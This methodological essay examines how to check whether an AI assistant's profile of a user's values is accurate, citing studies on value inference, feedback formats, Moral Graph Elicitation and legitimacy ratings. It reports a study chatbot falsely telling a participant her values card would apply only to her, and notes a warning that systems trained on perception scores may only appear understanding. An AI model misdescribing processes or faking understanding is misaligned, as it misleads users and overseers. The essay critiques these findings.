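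Checklists have the opposite fault, since people can tick almost anything that sounds sensible. The developer can reduce this problem by asking Ruth to rank the new considerations among the old ones. If she puts "how early I hear" above comfort, the profile lacks something important, but if all the additions end up at the bottom, the profile was nearly complete.

### A blind comparison with a rival

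What a blind comparison shows depends on which profile Ruth's is compared with. If she prefers her profile to its exact opposite, it at least isn't backwards. If she prefers it to the average profile of other bakers, it probably contains something specific to her. Comparing it with a profile made by another method shows which of the two she finds more accurate, though both could be poor.

Yun and colleagues used opposites and a rival method in their VAPT (Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit) study. They recruited 20 participants, with an average age of 23, through their own networks. Each participant texted a chatbot named Day in six to ten sessions, sending about 159 messages on average over 24 days. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as a good friend and did not mention values in its instructions. Participants also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, and a language model used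 their chats to answer it on their behalf.

In a long interview, participants first explored a map of the topics they had discussed, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. They then read answers that a model had written to five questions about values. Two of the questions were the same for everyone, and each participant had proposed the other three. Each question had four unlabelled answers, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6.

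| Basis for the model's answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Forer's demonstration shows why a baseline is needed, and the answers written from random values provide one. They scored near the middle of the scale, partly because some participants found them nice or general enough to suit anyone. The answers based on real information scored about a point or more higher, so participants were not accepting every answer. The gap between the answers based on chats and those based on the questionnaire is harder to interpret because participants were judging style as well as values, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge. Only the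 answers based on chats could copy a person's turns of phrase.

Participants then compared pairs of unlabelled charts of their values. In the final pair, one chart came from their own questionnaire answers and the other from the model's. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire's chart represented them better. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This is fair evidence that participants preferred the questionnaire's chart, but it had an advantage because they had given those answers themselves. They may have recognised the pattern, and the comparison partly tested whether they still agreed with their earlier answers.

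Of the five who chose the model's chart, one had misread several questions. Another thought she had kept to the middle of the scale, as she said Koreans tend to, and that the model had answered more as she would on a second try. A third had found many of the items ambiguous and felt that the model handled those best. In such cases, people may reject the profile built from their own answers because those answers were careless or cautious.

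For individual values, the model matched people's own ratings exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. Two ratings drawn at random from a six-point scale would match 17 per cent of the time and fall within one point 44 per cent of the time. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

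The model's individual mistakes followed a few patterns. It treated silence as indifference, as it did with the man who had never mentioned national security. It read too much into small incidents, and took one participant's cheap kebab as a sign that he didn't care about wealth. It confused related motives. A woman who had described herself as painfully shy got the top score for avoiding public shame, though she said she didn't much care what others thought of her. It also misjudged how strongly people held a value. One man enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot, and the model gave him a 5 for wanting power over people, while he had given himself a 2. Ruth's assistant could make any of these mistakes. If she jokes about hiding from the bank, it may conclude that she wants to be spared bad news.

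By the end, 13 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but this figure doesn't measure how accurate the profiles were. The statement was about AI in general, so a person could agree with it and still think their own chart was poor. Only five people had preferred the model's chart, so at least eight of the 13 had preferred the questionnaire's. Participants answered after a long session of maps, imitations and fluent explanations, and no comparison group received somebody else's profile. A generic profile might have convinced just as many. The 13 also include anyone who already believed this when the study began. Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual alignment, and treat what participants said as evidence only of how they perceived the system.

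### Measuring the feeling of being understood

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-statement scale for measuring whether users perceive an AI system as aligned with their values. With the help of seven experts, the researchers narrowed 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires to 106. About 600 people then rated those items after seeing one of six scenarios, such as a ride in a self-driving car or a chat with a travel agent. Eight statements in the final scale measure whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user, for example whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure whether its actions seem to reflect those values, for example whether it led the user away from what they wanted.

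Hegemann and colleagues did not run a retest. They reason that perceived alignment depends on a person's interactions with the system and isn't a stable characteristic of the person, so there is no reason to expect the same score later. This makes sense for a system in daily use, whose behaviour may change from day to day. But their participants rated fixed videos and texts. Asking some of them to rate the same video again a week later would have shown how much scores vary when the system's behaviour stays the same.

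Bad behaviour lowered scores on one part of the scale more than on the other. In one comparison, some participants watched a car make a careful left turn and others watched a risky one. The groups differed by 0.81 standard deviations on whether the car's actions reflected their values, but by only 0.24 on whether it understood them. In another, the travel agent planned a trip to London, Ontario, for someone who wanted to visit London, England, and ignored their wish to save money. The differences there were 0.96 and 0.45. People evidently lower their opinion of what a system does more than their opinion of how well it understands them, even when it has obviously got something wrong. So if Ruth feels understood, that is poor evidence that her profile is correct.

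The scale can still be useful for comparing Ruth's assistant with and without her profile. A single score means little because there are no norms to compare it with. Hegemann and colleagues also discuss using the scores to train AI systems, but warn that a system trained this way may learn to appear understanding without actually understanding the user. They recommend pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

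### Finding your own profile in a line-up

In a recognition test, Ruth has to pick out her own profile from real alternatives instead of giving her impression of the system. If all the profiles have the same style, flattery or good writing won't help her choose. Forer asked for this kind of evidence when he wrote that confirmations deserve confidence only if they differentiate among people.

Psychologists have tested whether people can recognise their own judgement policies, meaning the weights they give to different pieces of information when they judge a series of cases. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), participants tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included other people's, and more of them succeeded than would be expected from guessing. People often describe their weights badly when asked to state them, so asking them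 to recognise their policy can reveal self-knowledge that a direct question misses.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test, in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among other doctors'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. So fitted weights, like Ruth's 0.8 and 0.5, aren't necessarily harder for people to recognise than their own accounts, although this comparison alone doesn't show that the doctors recognised either kind well.

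To score a line-up, the developer compares the number of correct picks with what guessing would produce. Suppose 20 of the assistant's customers each see four profiles, one of which is theirs. Guessing would give 20 × 0.25 = 5 correct picks on average. The probability of getting at least *k* right by guessing is:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(20, j) × 0.25ʲ × 0.75²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 20

The p-value is 0.102 for eight correct picks and 0.041 for nine, so the group needs at least nine to get below 0.05.

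Nine correct picks would still be a modest result. If a share *r* of the customers recognise their profile and the rest guess, the expected success rate is *r* + (1 − *r*)/4. Nine out of 20 is 45 per cent, which gives an *r* of about 0.27, so roughly a quarter of the customers would have recognised their profile. A study of this size can also miss a real effect. If a third of customers could recognise their profiles, the expected success rate would be 50 per cent, but one study in four would still end with eight or fewer correct picks.

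The choice of strangers matters as much as their number. The other three profiles should come from small-business owners, preferably bakers, because if they belong to a student, a nurse and a retired judge, Ruth can find hers by looking for the one that mentions cash flow. Names, places and anecdotes should be removed from all four. If her values card mentioned the landlord who sold the building, she would be recognising the interview rather than her values. She might also remember some of her questionnaire answers, which is a reason to wait a few weeks.

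A group result doesn't show whether Ruth's own profile is right, and a single correct pick from four is weak evidence because a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Repeating the line-up with new strangers wouldn't help, because she could identify her profile as the only one to appear twice. The developer could instead use one line-up of 20 profiles, where the chance of a lucky guess is 5 per cent. Alternatively, the developer could divide her profile into three parts, covering different subjects, and give each part its own line-up of four. The chance of guessing all three correctly is 1 in 64.

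If Ruth picks the wrong profile, her own may be inaccurate, but there are other explanations. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes tests of self-insight as comparisons between two models, one that researchers infer statistically from a person's judgements and one that the person describes. Either model can be faulty. If the weights predict Ruth's held-out choices well and she still doesn't recognise the weights as hers, the problem is probably her self-knowledge. She may also fail because the profiles are too alike. If nearly every baker wants bad news delivered early and plainly, her profile could be correct and still be indistinguishable from a stranger's. The assistant would then serve her well enough, but it could have done so without interviewing her.

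## Comparing methods with one another

So far the developer has checked one profile at a time, but Ruth now has three: questionnaire scores, the weights from her message pairs and a values card from the interview. If they all describe the same values, they should agree. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Questionnaire scores are affected by how people habitually use rating scales, choices between messages by shortcuts, and interviews by what the person happens to remember. An error from one of these causes probably won't recur in the other two profiles.

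Campbell and Fiske introduced the classic design for this test in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They put reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Giving Ruth the same questionnaire twice is at the reliability end, and comparing her answers with her choices is near the validity end.

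### Several values by several methods

Checking a single value isn't enough, because every score mixes what the person values with how they respond to that kind of task. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several values, each by several methods, in the same people. Suppose a few hundred bakery owners fill in a questionnaire and also choose between messages that vary in candour, comfort and how early the news arrives. These correlations are invented:

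| | Questionnaire: candour | Questionnaire: comfort | Questionnaire: early news | Choices: candour | Choices: comfort | Choices: early news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: candour | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire: comfort | 0.45 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Questionnaire: early news | 0.40 | 0.35 | (0.70) | | | |
| Choices: candour | **0.55** | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.70) | | |
| Choices: comfort | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.35 | (0.70) | |
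| Choices: early news | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.65) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones compare the same value across the two methods. Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

1. The bold figures should be clearly above zero.
2. Each should be higher than the correlations between different values measured by different methods.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different values measured by the same method.
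4. The values should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the developer compares.

Candour passes because its bold figure of 0.55 is higher than both the 0.20 and 0.15 that link it to other values across methods and the 0.45 and 0.40 that link it to other values within the questionnaire. Comfort passes too. Early news fails because its questionnaire score has a correlation of only 0.10 with the choices about early news but 0.40 with the questionnaire score for candour, so the two methods measure largely different things under that name. The fourth condition holds throughout because the correlation is always strongest between candour and comfort and weakest between comfort and early news.

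The table also shows that the questionnaire alone would give a false finding, that owners who want plain messages also want comforting ones. Candour and comfort correlate at 0.45 within the questionnaire but only 0.20 across methods. Much of the 0.45 probably comes from people who mark everything high. Centring the scores reduces this effect, but it also lowers the correlations between different values.

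Real tables are often worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which classmates rated schoolchildren on several traits and a word-association test measured the same traits. In the classmates' ratings, courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the ratings of courtesy correlated with the test's measure of courtesy at only 0.13, and the equivalent figure for honesty was 0.12. The classmates were apparently recording a general good or bad impression. In a later study, people's attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 in an interview, which a researcher with no other data might have taken for a general attitude to authority. But their attitude to the boss in the interview correlated at −0.10 with their attitude to the boss on a checklist of traits.

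Two questionnaires can agree too easily for the same reason. If one asks Ruth whether "it is important to her to hear bad news plainly" and the other whether she "prefers plain speaking when the news is bad", her answers will match because the two items mean nearly the same thing. She will also bring the same rating habits and view of herself to both. Methods that use the same language model can also share its assumptions. If one model writes Ruth's values card and infers her values from her chats, its assumptions about what bakers want can affect both profiles. Comparing questionnaire answers with values inferred from chats, as Yun and colleagues did, is a harder test because the two methods have less in common.

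Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original guidelines provide no significance tests and rely on raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error. In their updated version, researchers measure each combination of value and method with several items, use a statistical model to separate out the error, and test whether the same-value correlations are higher on average than the others. This needs a lot of data; their demonstration used 18,047 students.

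All these correlations are calculated across people, so they can't show whether Ruth's own profiles agree. To test that, the developer can count how often her questionnaire profile and her choice profile predict the same choice, as in the stability test, then repeat the count with another baker's choice profile in place of hers. If the second count is as high as the first, the two methods agree only on what bakers in general want.

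### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error weakens correlations. Even if a questionnaire and a choice task measured exactly the same value, slips in both would keep their scores from lining up. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of method 1 × reliability of method 2)

If two methods correlate at 0.40 and each has a reliability of 0.70, the correlation corrected for random error is 0.40 / √(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.571. The methods then share about 33 per cent of their variance (0.571²), compared with 16 per cent before the correction. Random error can't explain the two thirds that is still unshared.

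In the invented table, the correction raises early news only from 0.10 to 0.15, so unreliability doesn't explain that failure either.

The correction magnifies uncertainty along with the correlation. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.55, which becomes 0.32 to 0.79 after the correction, even if the developer knows the reliabilities exactly. When reliabilities are low, the correction can produce an impossible correlation above 1. For example, two methods with reliabilities of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.40 would get a corrected value of 1.33. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, repeat the advice to correct only when both reliabilities are at least 0.70. The formula also assumes that the errors of the two methods are unrelated. If Ruth does both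 tasks on the same bad afternoon, her mood affects both scores, and the corrected figure will be too high.

### When the answer format changes the ranking

In the preference reversals behind Slovic's constructive view, people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average:

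(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9

Players chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher 88 per cent of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They added stronger incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent under pressure, but that doesn't show which of their earlier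 answers was the true one.

In a later experiment, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced nearly two thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot, naming an amount of cash they would rather have had than the bet. Slovic explains that a question about money draws attention to the amounts of money in the options. People seem to start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. If the developer asked Ruth what she would pay for each feature of a message, she might give more weight to early warning of a cash shortage, and less to comfort, simply because the warning concerns money.

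Different ways of asking for a price also produce different answers. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* cites a study of what people would pay for improved river flows in the Grand Canyon. The estimate was $91 when people said yes or no to a given sum, $46 when they picked from a card of amounts, and $32 when they named their own figure.

AI developers face a similar choice of format when they collect human feedback to train models. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two common formats using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In one, annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. These rankings matched the direct comparisons on only 40.6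 per cent of 500 pairs.

The formats picked opposite winners for only 14 per cent of pairs. For another 45 per cent, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They agreed on the rest, but given how often each verdict came up, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 33 per cent of pairs, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.11.

Some of that inconsistency may come from disagreement between annotators rather than from the format, since the ratings and rankings seem to have come from different annotators in at least some cases. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between ratings and rankings is 63 per cent. This rough comparison suggests that the two formats disagreed about as much as annotators using the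 same format do. The answers in the inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality, and noisy judgements would be most likely to conflict on such pairs.

The next experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives stronger evidence that format matters. They trained one scoring model on ratings and another on rankings, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people ranked the picks against another model's answers, the ranking-trained model's picks won 11.2 percentage points more often than ordinary Alpaca answers did, and the rating-trained model's picks 5.3 points more often. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The ranking-trained model therefore looked clearly better only when people evaluated the answers by ranking them.

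### When an option is missing

In the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, millions of people chose which of two groups a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers estimated how much nine features mattered in these choices, and reported several preferences, including for sparing the young, women and people of high status. Bigman and Gray (2020) objected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the survey gave people no way to ask for equal treatment.

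They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions than the Moral Machine's, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. About half of them could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent of those people did so for men and women. Among the people who didn't have that option, 87.7 per cent chose to save women. Their answers as a whole closely matched the Moral Machine's, so the difference can't be due to a different sample or to simpler questions.

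Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, from the Moral Machine team, replied that the wording favoured equality, since the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, where the third option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Equality was still the most popular answer for gender, at 92.6 per cent, but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. According to the reply, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. So people had a real preference for equality that was hidden when the option was missing, but the first wording of that option exaggerated it.

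The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from a third method. After 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The settings of the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider confirmed the strong preferences for sparing humans over pets, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who cross legally. For gender and fitness, where the original preferences were weak, the most common setting was equal treatment. The methods clearly conflicted only on social status, where people's choices favoured high-status characters but the most common slider setting was equal treatment.

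This agreement is weak evidence because each slider started roughly where the user's own choices had placed it, and Hall and colleagues' experiment with reversed answers showed how readily people accept a position attributed to them. The reply partly addressed this by looking separately at sliders that people had moved, and found much the same pattern, but those people may not have moved them far. For an independent comparison, the sliders would have had to start at random positions, or people would have had to set them in a separate session. Similarly, if Ruth's questionnaire arrives with answers already filled in from her message choices, her final answers will probably agree with those choices.

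### What people say and what they choose

The largest gaps tend to appear between questionnaires and behaviour. Researchers have measured willingness to take risks in more ways than almost any value, although it isn't itself a value in the sense used here. Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of it during a day-long session. The measures came from questionnaires about attitudes to risk, reports of habits such as smoking and gambling, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Most of the tasks had real money at stake. A subsample of 109 people repeated all the measures six months later.

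| Average correlation with | Questionnaires | Reported habits | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Reported habits | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Same measure six months later | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Unreliability accounts for little of the gap between questionnaires and tasks. Correcting for it with these averages raises the correlation from 0.06 to only about 0.11. The gap also persisted when Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately.

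The figures suggest that the questionnaires were more revealing than the tasks. The tasks barely agreed with one another, so they didn't show a single pattern of behaviour that the questionnaires could have missed. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a score for what the measures had in common. It covered the questionnaires and reported habits but almost none of the tasks, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 over six months. They suggest that each task may prompt its own strategy, or that the sums at stake were too small for people to take seriously.

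The link between questionnaires and habits is weaker support than it appears, because people reported their own habits too. Someone who likes to seem daring may exaggerate in both. Reports by other people are a better check. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which reports from people who knew the participants correlated at about 0.5 with questionnaires and about 0.1 with tasks.

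Huang, Qin and colleagues made a similar comparison with values themselves in *Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026). They gave Americans the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and then a series of dilemmas adapted from requests for advice on Reddit. In one, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old son is about to meet his father's new girlfriend at a party. Each dilemma had four possible responses, each representing a different one of Schwartz's ten basic values. The mother could, for example, insist on her right to be consulted or propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. The researchers used 107 choices per person and counted how often the person chose the response representing each value. Of 55 participants, 47 passed enough attention checks to stay in the analysis.

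The two methods correlated at 0.41, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a gap between the values people declare and those they act on. But they seem to have calculated this figure from the group's average score on each of the ten values. With ten data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.83, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a very strong one. A correlation of averages also can't show whether the people who rate benevolence highest are the ones who choose benevolent responses. To find out, the researchers would have to correlate individuals' scores on each value across the two methods, as in Campbell and Fiske's table.

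The response options, which two language models wrote, may explain part of the gap. In a sample of 50 questions, experts correctly identified the value behind an option 91.3 per cent of the time, but the four options may still not be equally sensible. If the option for power usually sounds rude and the option for benevolence sounds tactful, most people will pick the tactful one whatever their values. Huang and colleagues also found that participants' average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of ten language models, as we would expect if some options were simply better advice. Participants' answers were also somewhat noisy. When five dilemmas reappeared with the options in a new order, people picked the same option 69.4 per cent of the time.

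### Three explanations for a disagreement

Suppose Ruth's questionnaire puts candour well above comfort, but her choices give comfort more weight. One of the methods may be faulty, the methods may measure different things, or Ruth may have no settled value to measure. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues similarly left open whether the two survey methods were measuring "a single, stable set of preferences" in different ways or drawing out different parts of preferences that people hadn't yet settled.

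If one method is faulty, fixing a specific defect in it should close the gap. Perhaps the plain messages in Ruth's pairs were all brisk, and she was rejecting their tone. If she picks the plain messages once they are warmer, and her questionnaire scores haven't changed, the original pairs were at fault. A low retest correlation is another warning sign, but it can't explain a consistent difference in one direction.

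If two methods both give stable results and each predicts something the other doesn't, they probably measure different things. Ruth's questionnaire might predict what she tells a friend to demand from an accountant, while her choices predict which version of a report she opens before work. Her standards would then differ from her habits, and each profile could be accurate about one of them. Marsh and colleagues recommend considering this possibility from the start, because what one researcher dismisses as an effect of the method may be meaningful to another.

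To find out whether people have a settled value, the developer can vary something that shouldn't affect their answers, such as the order of the tasks. Half of the assistant's customers fill in the questionnaire first, and the other half start with the message pairs. Customers with settled values should give about the same answers in either order. If each group's second set of answers follows whatever its first task encouraged, the first task probably helped to create the value. People also like to appear consistent, which could produce the same pattern, so the developer can leave a week or more between the tasks and check whether order still affects the answers.

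This last explanation could still be true even if each method gives consistent answers. The casino players very regularly priced the long shot higher, and they would probably have done so again if they had repeated the pricing task.

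## Testing whether the process is seen as legitimate

Suppose the developer now wants a single default for how the assistant delivers bad news to every bakery that uses it. Even if Ruth's profile is accurate, it is one input among many, and she may get a default she wouldn't have chosen. Legitimacy ratings measure whether she and the other owners accept how the developer arrived at the default.

A legitimacy survey should ask whether the developer consulted the right people, whether it treated their answers fairly, and whether the result is acceptable even to those who wanted something else. Klingefjord and colleagues sort such questions using political theory's distinction between input and output legitimacy. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe it drew on an appropriate group and counted their contributions appropriately. It has output legitimacy if its results compare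 well with those of other processes, look like good compromises between the groups concerned, and can be verified.

Whether Ruth sees the process as legitimate is a separate question from whether her profile is right. She may agree with every word of her profile and still object that the developer interviewed only owners of large bakeries, or that a simple vote ignored how strongly the minority felt. She may also think the vote was fair even though the interviewer misunderstood her.

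Ratings measure whether people see a process as legitimate, but political philosophers ask whether it deserves to be accepted, which popularity alone can't settle. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central challenge for theorists is to identify fair principles for AI that people endorse on reflection despite widely different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. A rating on a five-point scale at the end of an online study is weak evidence of reflection, and people can call a process fair without knowing whom it left out.

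### Interviews, cards and votes

Klingefjord and colleagues collected legitimacy ratings for their method, Moral Graph Elicitation. They recruited a sample of 500 people that matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious requests to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the third was a question about what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

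A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admired who did. It used the answers to write a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97 per cent ended up with a card.

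The lists are meant to show what people mean by a word. "Honesty", for example, could become a card about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, phrasing things so that the other person doesn't misunderstand, or saying what feels true even when it is hard. An assistant that followed the first card would tell Ruth how uncertain its July forecast was, while one that followed the second would check that she hadn't mistaken July for a slow month.

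To combine the cards, the researchers asked people which values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who had switched from one value to another when making choices, such as a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If enough people agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, or moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. It leaves out the comparisons on which people disagreed about the direction, about 4 per cent of the total.

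The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, PageRank also counts the support for A towards D, so its ranking can differ from a plain count. The value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank order as more participants voted, but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method brings out relevant experience. The choice of rule also affected the result, as it did for the five bakery owners.

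The process took a median of 15 minutes. In the survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed each person their value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. They report that 89 per cent thought their value was in a fair position.

For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations with 300 participants each on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. One copied Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that used Polis to choose rules for a chatbot, and the other asked only about the abortion request. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

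Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask whether people thought an appropriate group had been consulted, which is half of input legitimacy as they define it. They also acknowledge that, for output legitimacy, they collected opinions about the graph but not about the behaviour of a model trained on it or the effects of such a model on society.

### How much the ratings show

The figure of 89.1 per cent is high partly because people who can revise a card until they like it will mostly say afterwards that it represents them. It is therefore weak evidence that the method worked, although a low figure would have revealed a serious fault.

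The revisions also didn't always work. In an interview printed in the paper, a woman began by calling abortion murder. Her card said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to do this would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". When she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", the chatbot thanked her and submitted it without adding that condition. But the developers wanted to build one model for everybody, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the study from their organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute. If she went on to rate the process as fair, her rating was based on the chatbot's false description of it.

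Many participants also shared a card. When a new card closely matched an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card and asked how well it fitted. In a later check, 95 per cent felt that the shared card represented them well. The matching may have been very good, or the cards may have been general enough to suit most people who had picked the same request, like the personality sketch that Forer gave to all his students. Showing some participants a random card from the same request would have helped to separate these explanations.

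Another result raises the same doubt. Participants saw six cards, some written for their own request and some for the other two, and selected those they thought wise to apply to their own request. They chose 38.2 per cent of the cards written for the same request and 38.3 per cent of those written for a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. Vague cards would produce the same result, because a card that could mean almost anything fits a request about abortion as well as one about homework. Participants rejected more than 60 per cent of the cards, so they weren't accepting everything. But the system had picked the six cards for their similarity to the participant's own card, which would also shrink any difference between the two rates.

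A better test would be to show people two replies to the same request, each written to follow a different card. If they can't tell which reply follows which card, the cards are too vague to guide a model.

It is also unclear what the 89 per cent who spoke of fairness agreed to. According to the main text, they thought their own value was in a fair position. According to an appendix, their value had lost and they endorsed the winner ahead of it. The second claim is much stronger, since Ruth could accept that other owners had outvoted her without coming to prefer gentle messages. According to the abstract, 89 per cent judged the whole graph fair, although the question was about three of its 85 values.

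One weakness of the votes behind the graph is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the outcome, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. To test this, researchers could give half the participants the story in reverse, with the parent moving from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also said that this parent had become wiser, the votes would be measuring how convincing the stories are.

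The comparison with Polis doesn't remove these doubts. The Moral Graph participants had a personal conversation about a request they had picked, while the Polis participants voted on strangers' statements about a question they were given. Participants may have rated the conversation higher because it was more enjoyable, regardless of how their answers were later used. The method's developers also wrote the survey and ran all three studies, with funding from OpenAI. The figures may still be right, but someone with no stake in the method should repeat the comparison.

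In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph and expected to learn soon whether users preferred it. The project's page on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, sets a stricter standard of legitimacy than their survey did: users of the resulting model, as well as participants, should agree that the model operates on a fair selection of human values. No results from users appear to have been published.

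### Liking the result

People's ratings of a process also depend on outcome favourability, which is how closely the decision matches their own preference. That preference needn't be selfish. For example, someone may oppose a charge for driving into the city because it would hurt poor people who have no other way to get to work.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) measured its influence in 27 experiments in Sweden. In 18 of them, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols from local schools. They first said which outcome they preferred, then learned what the decision was and who had made it. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 each on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class made the decision. Afterwards,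 participants rated on seven-point scales how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the decision.

Getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. In one experiment, 312 adults learned that either a referendum or expert officials had settled the question of religious symbols. With the variables scaled from 0 to 1, the effects on acceptance were:

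Procedure: −0.011 + (0.285 × 0.378) = 0.097

Preferred outcome: 0.323 + (0.196 × 0.378) = 0.397

The first number in each line is the direct effect. The brackets contain the indirect effect, in which the procedure (0.285) or the outcome (0.196) changes how fair people think the process was, and perceived fairness then changes how willing they are to accept the decision (0.378). So the referendum and winning both made the process seem fairer, and winning also increased acceptance directly.

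The 0.196 is the most worrying number for legitimacy ratings, because people were supposed to be judging only the process. This result was not unusual. In the eight experiments that compared a direct vote with a decision by experts, a direct vote raised the fairness rating by an average of about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 1.5.

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* similarly reports that people in two survey experiments with the general population found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

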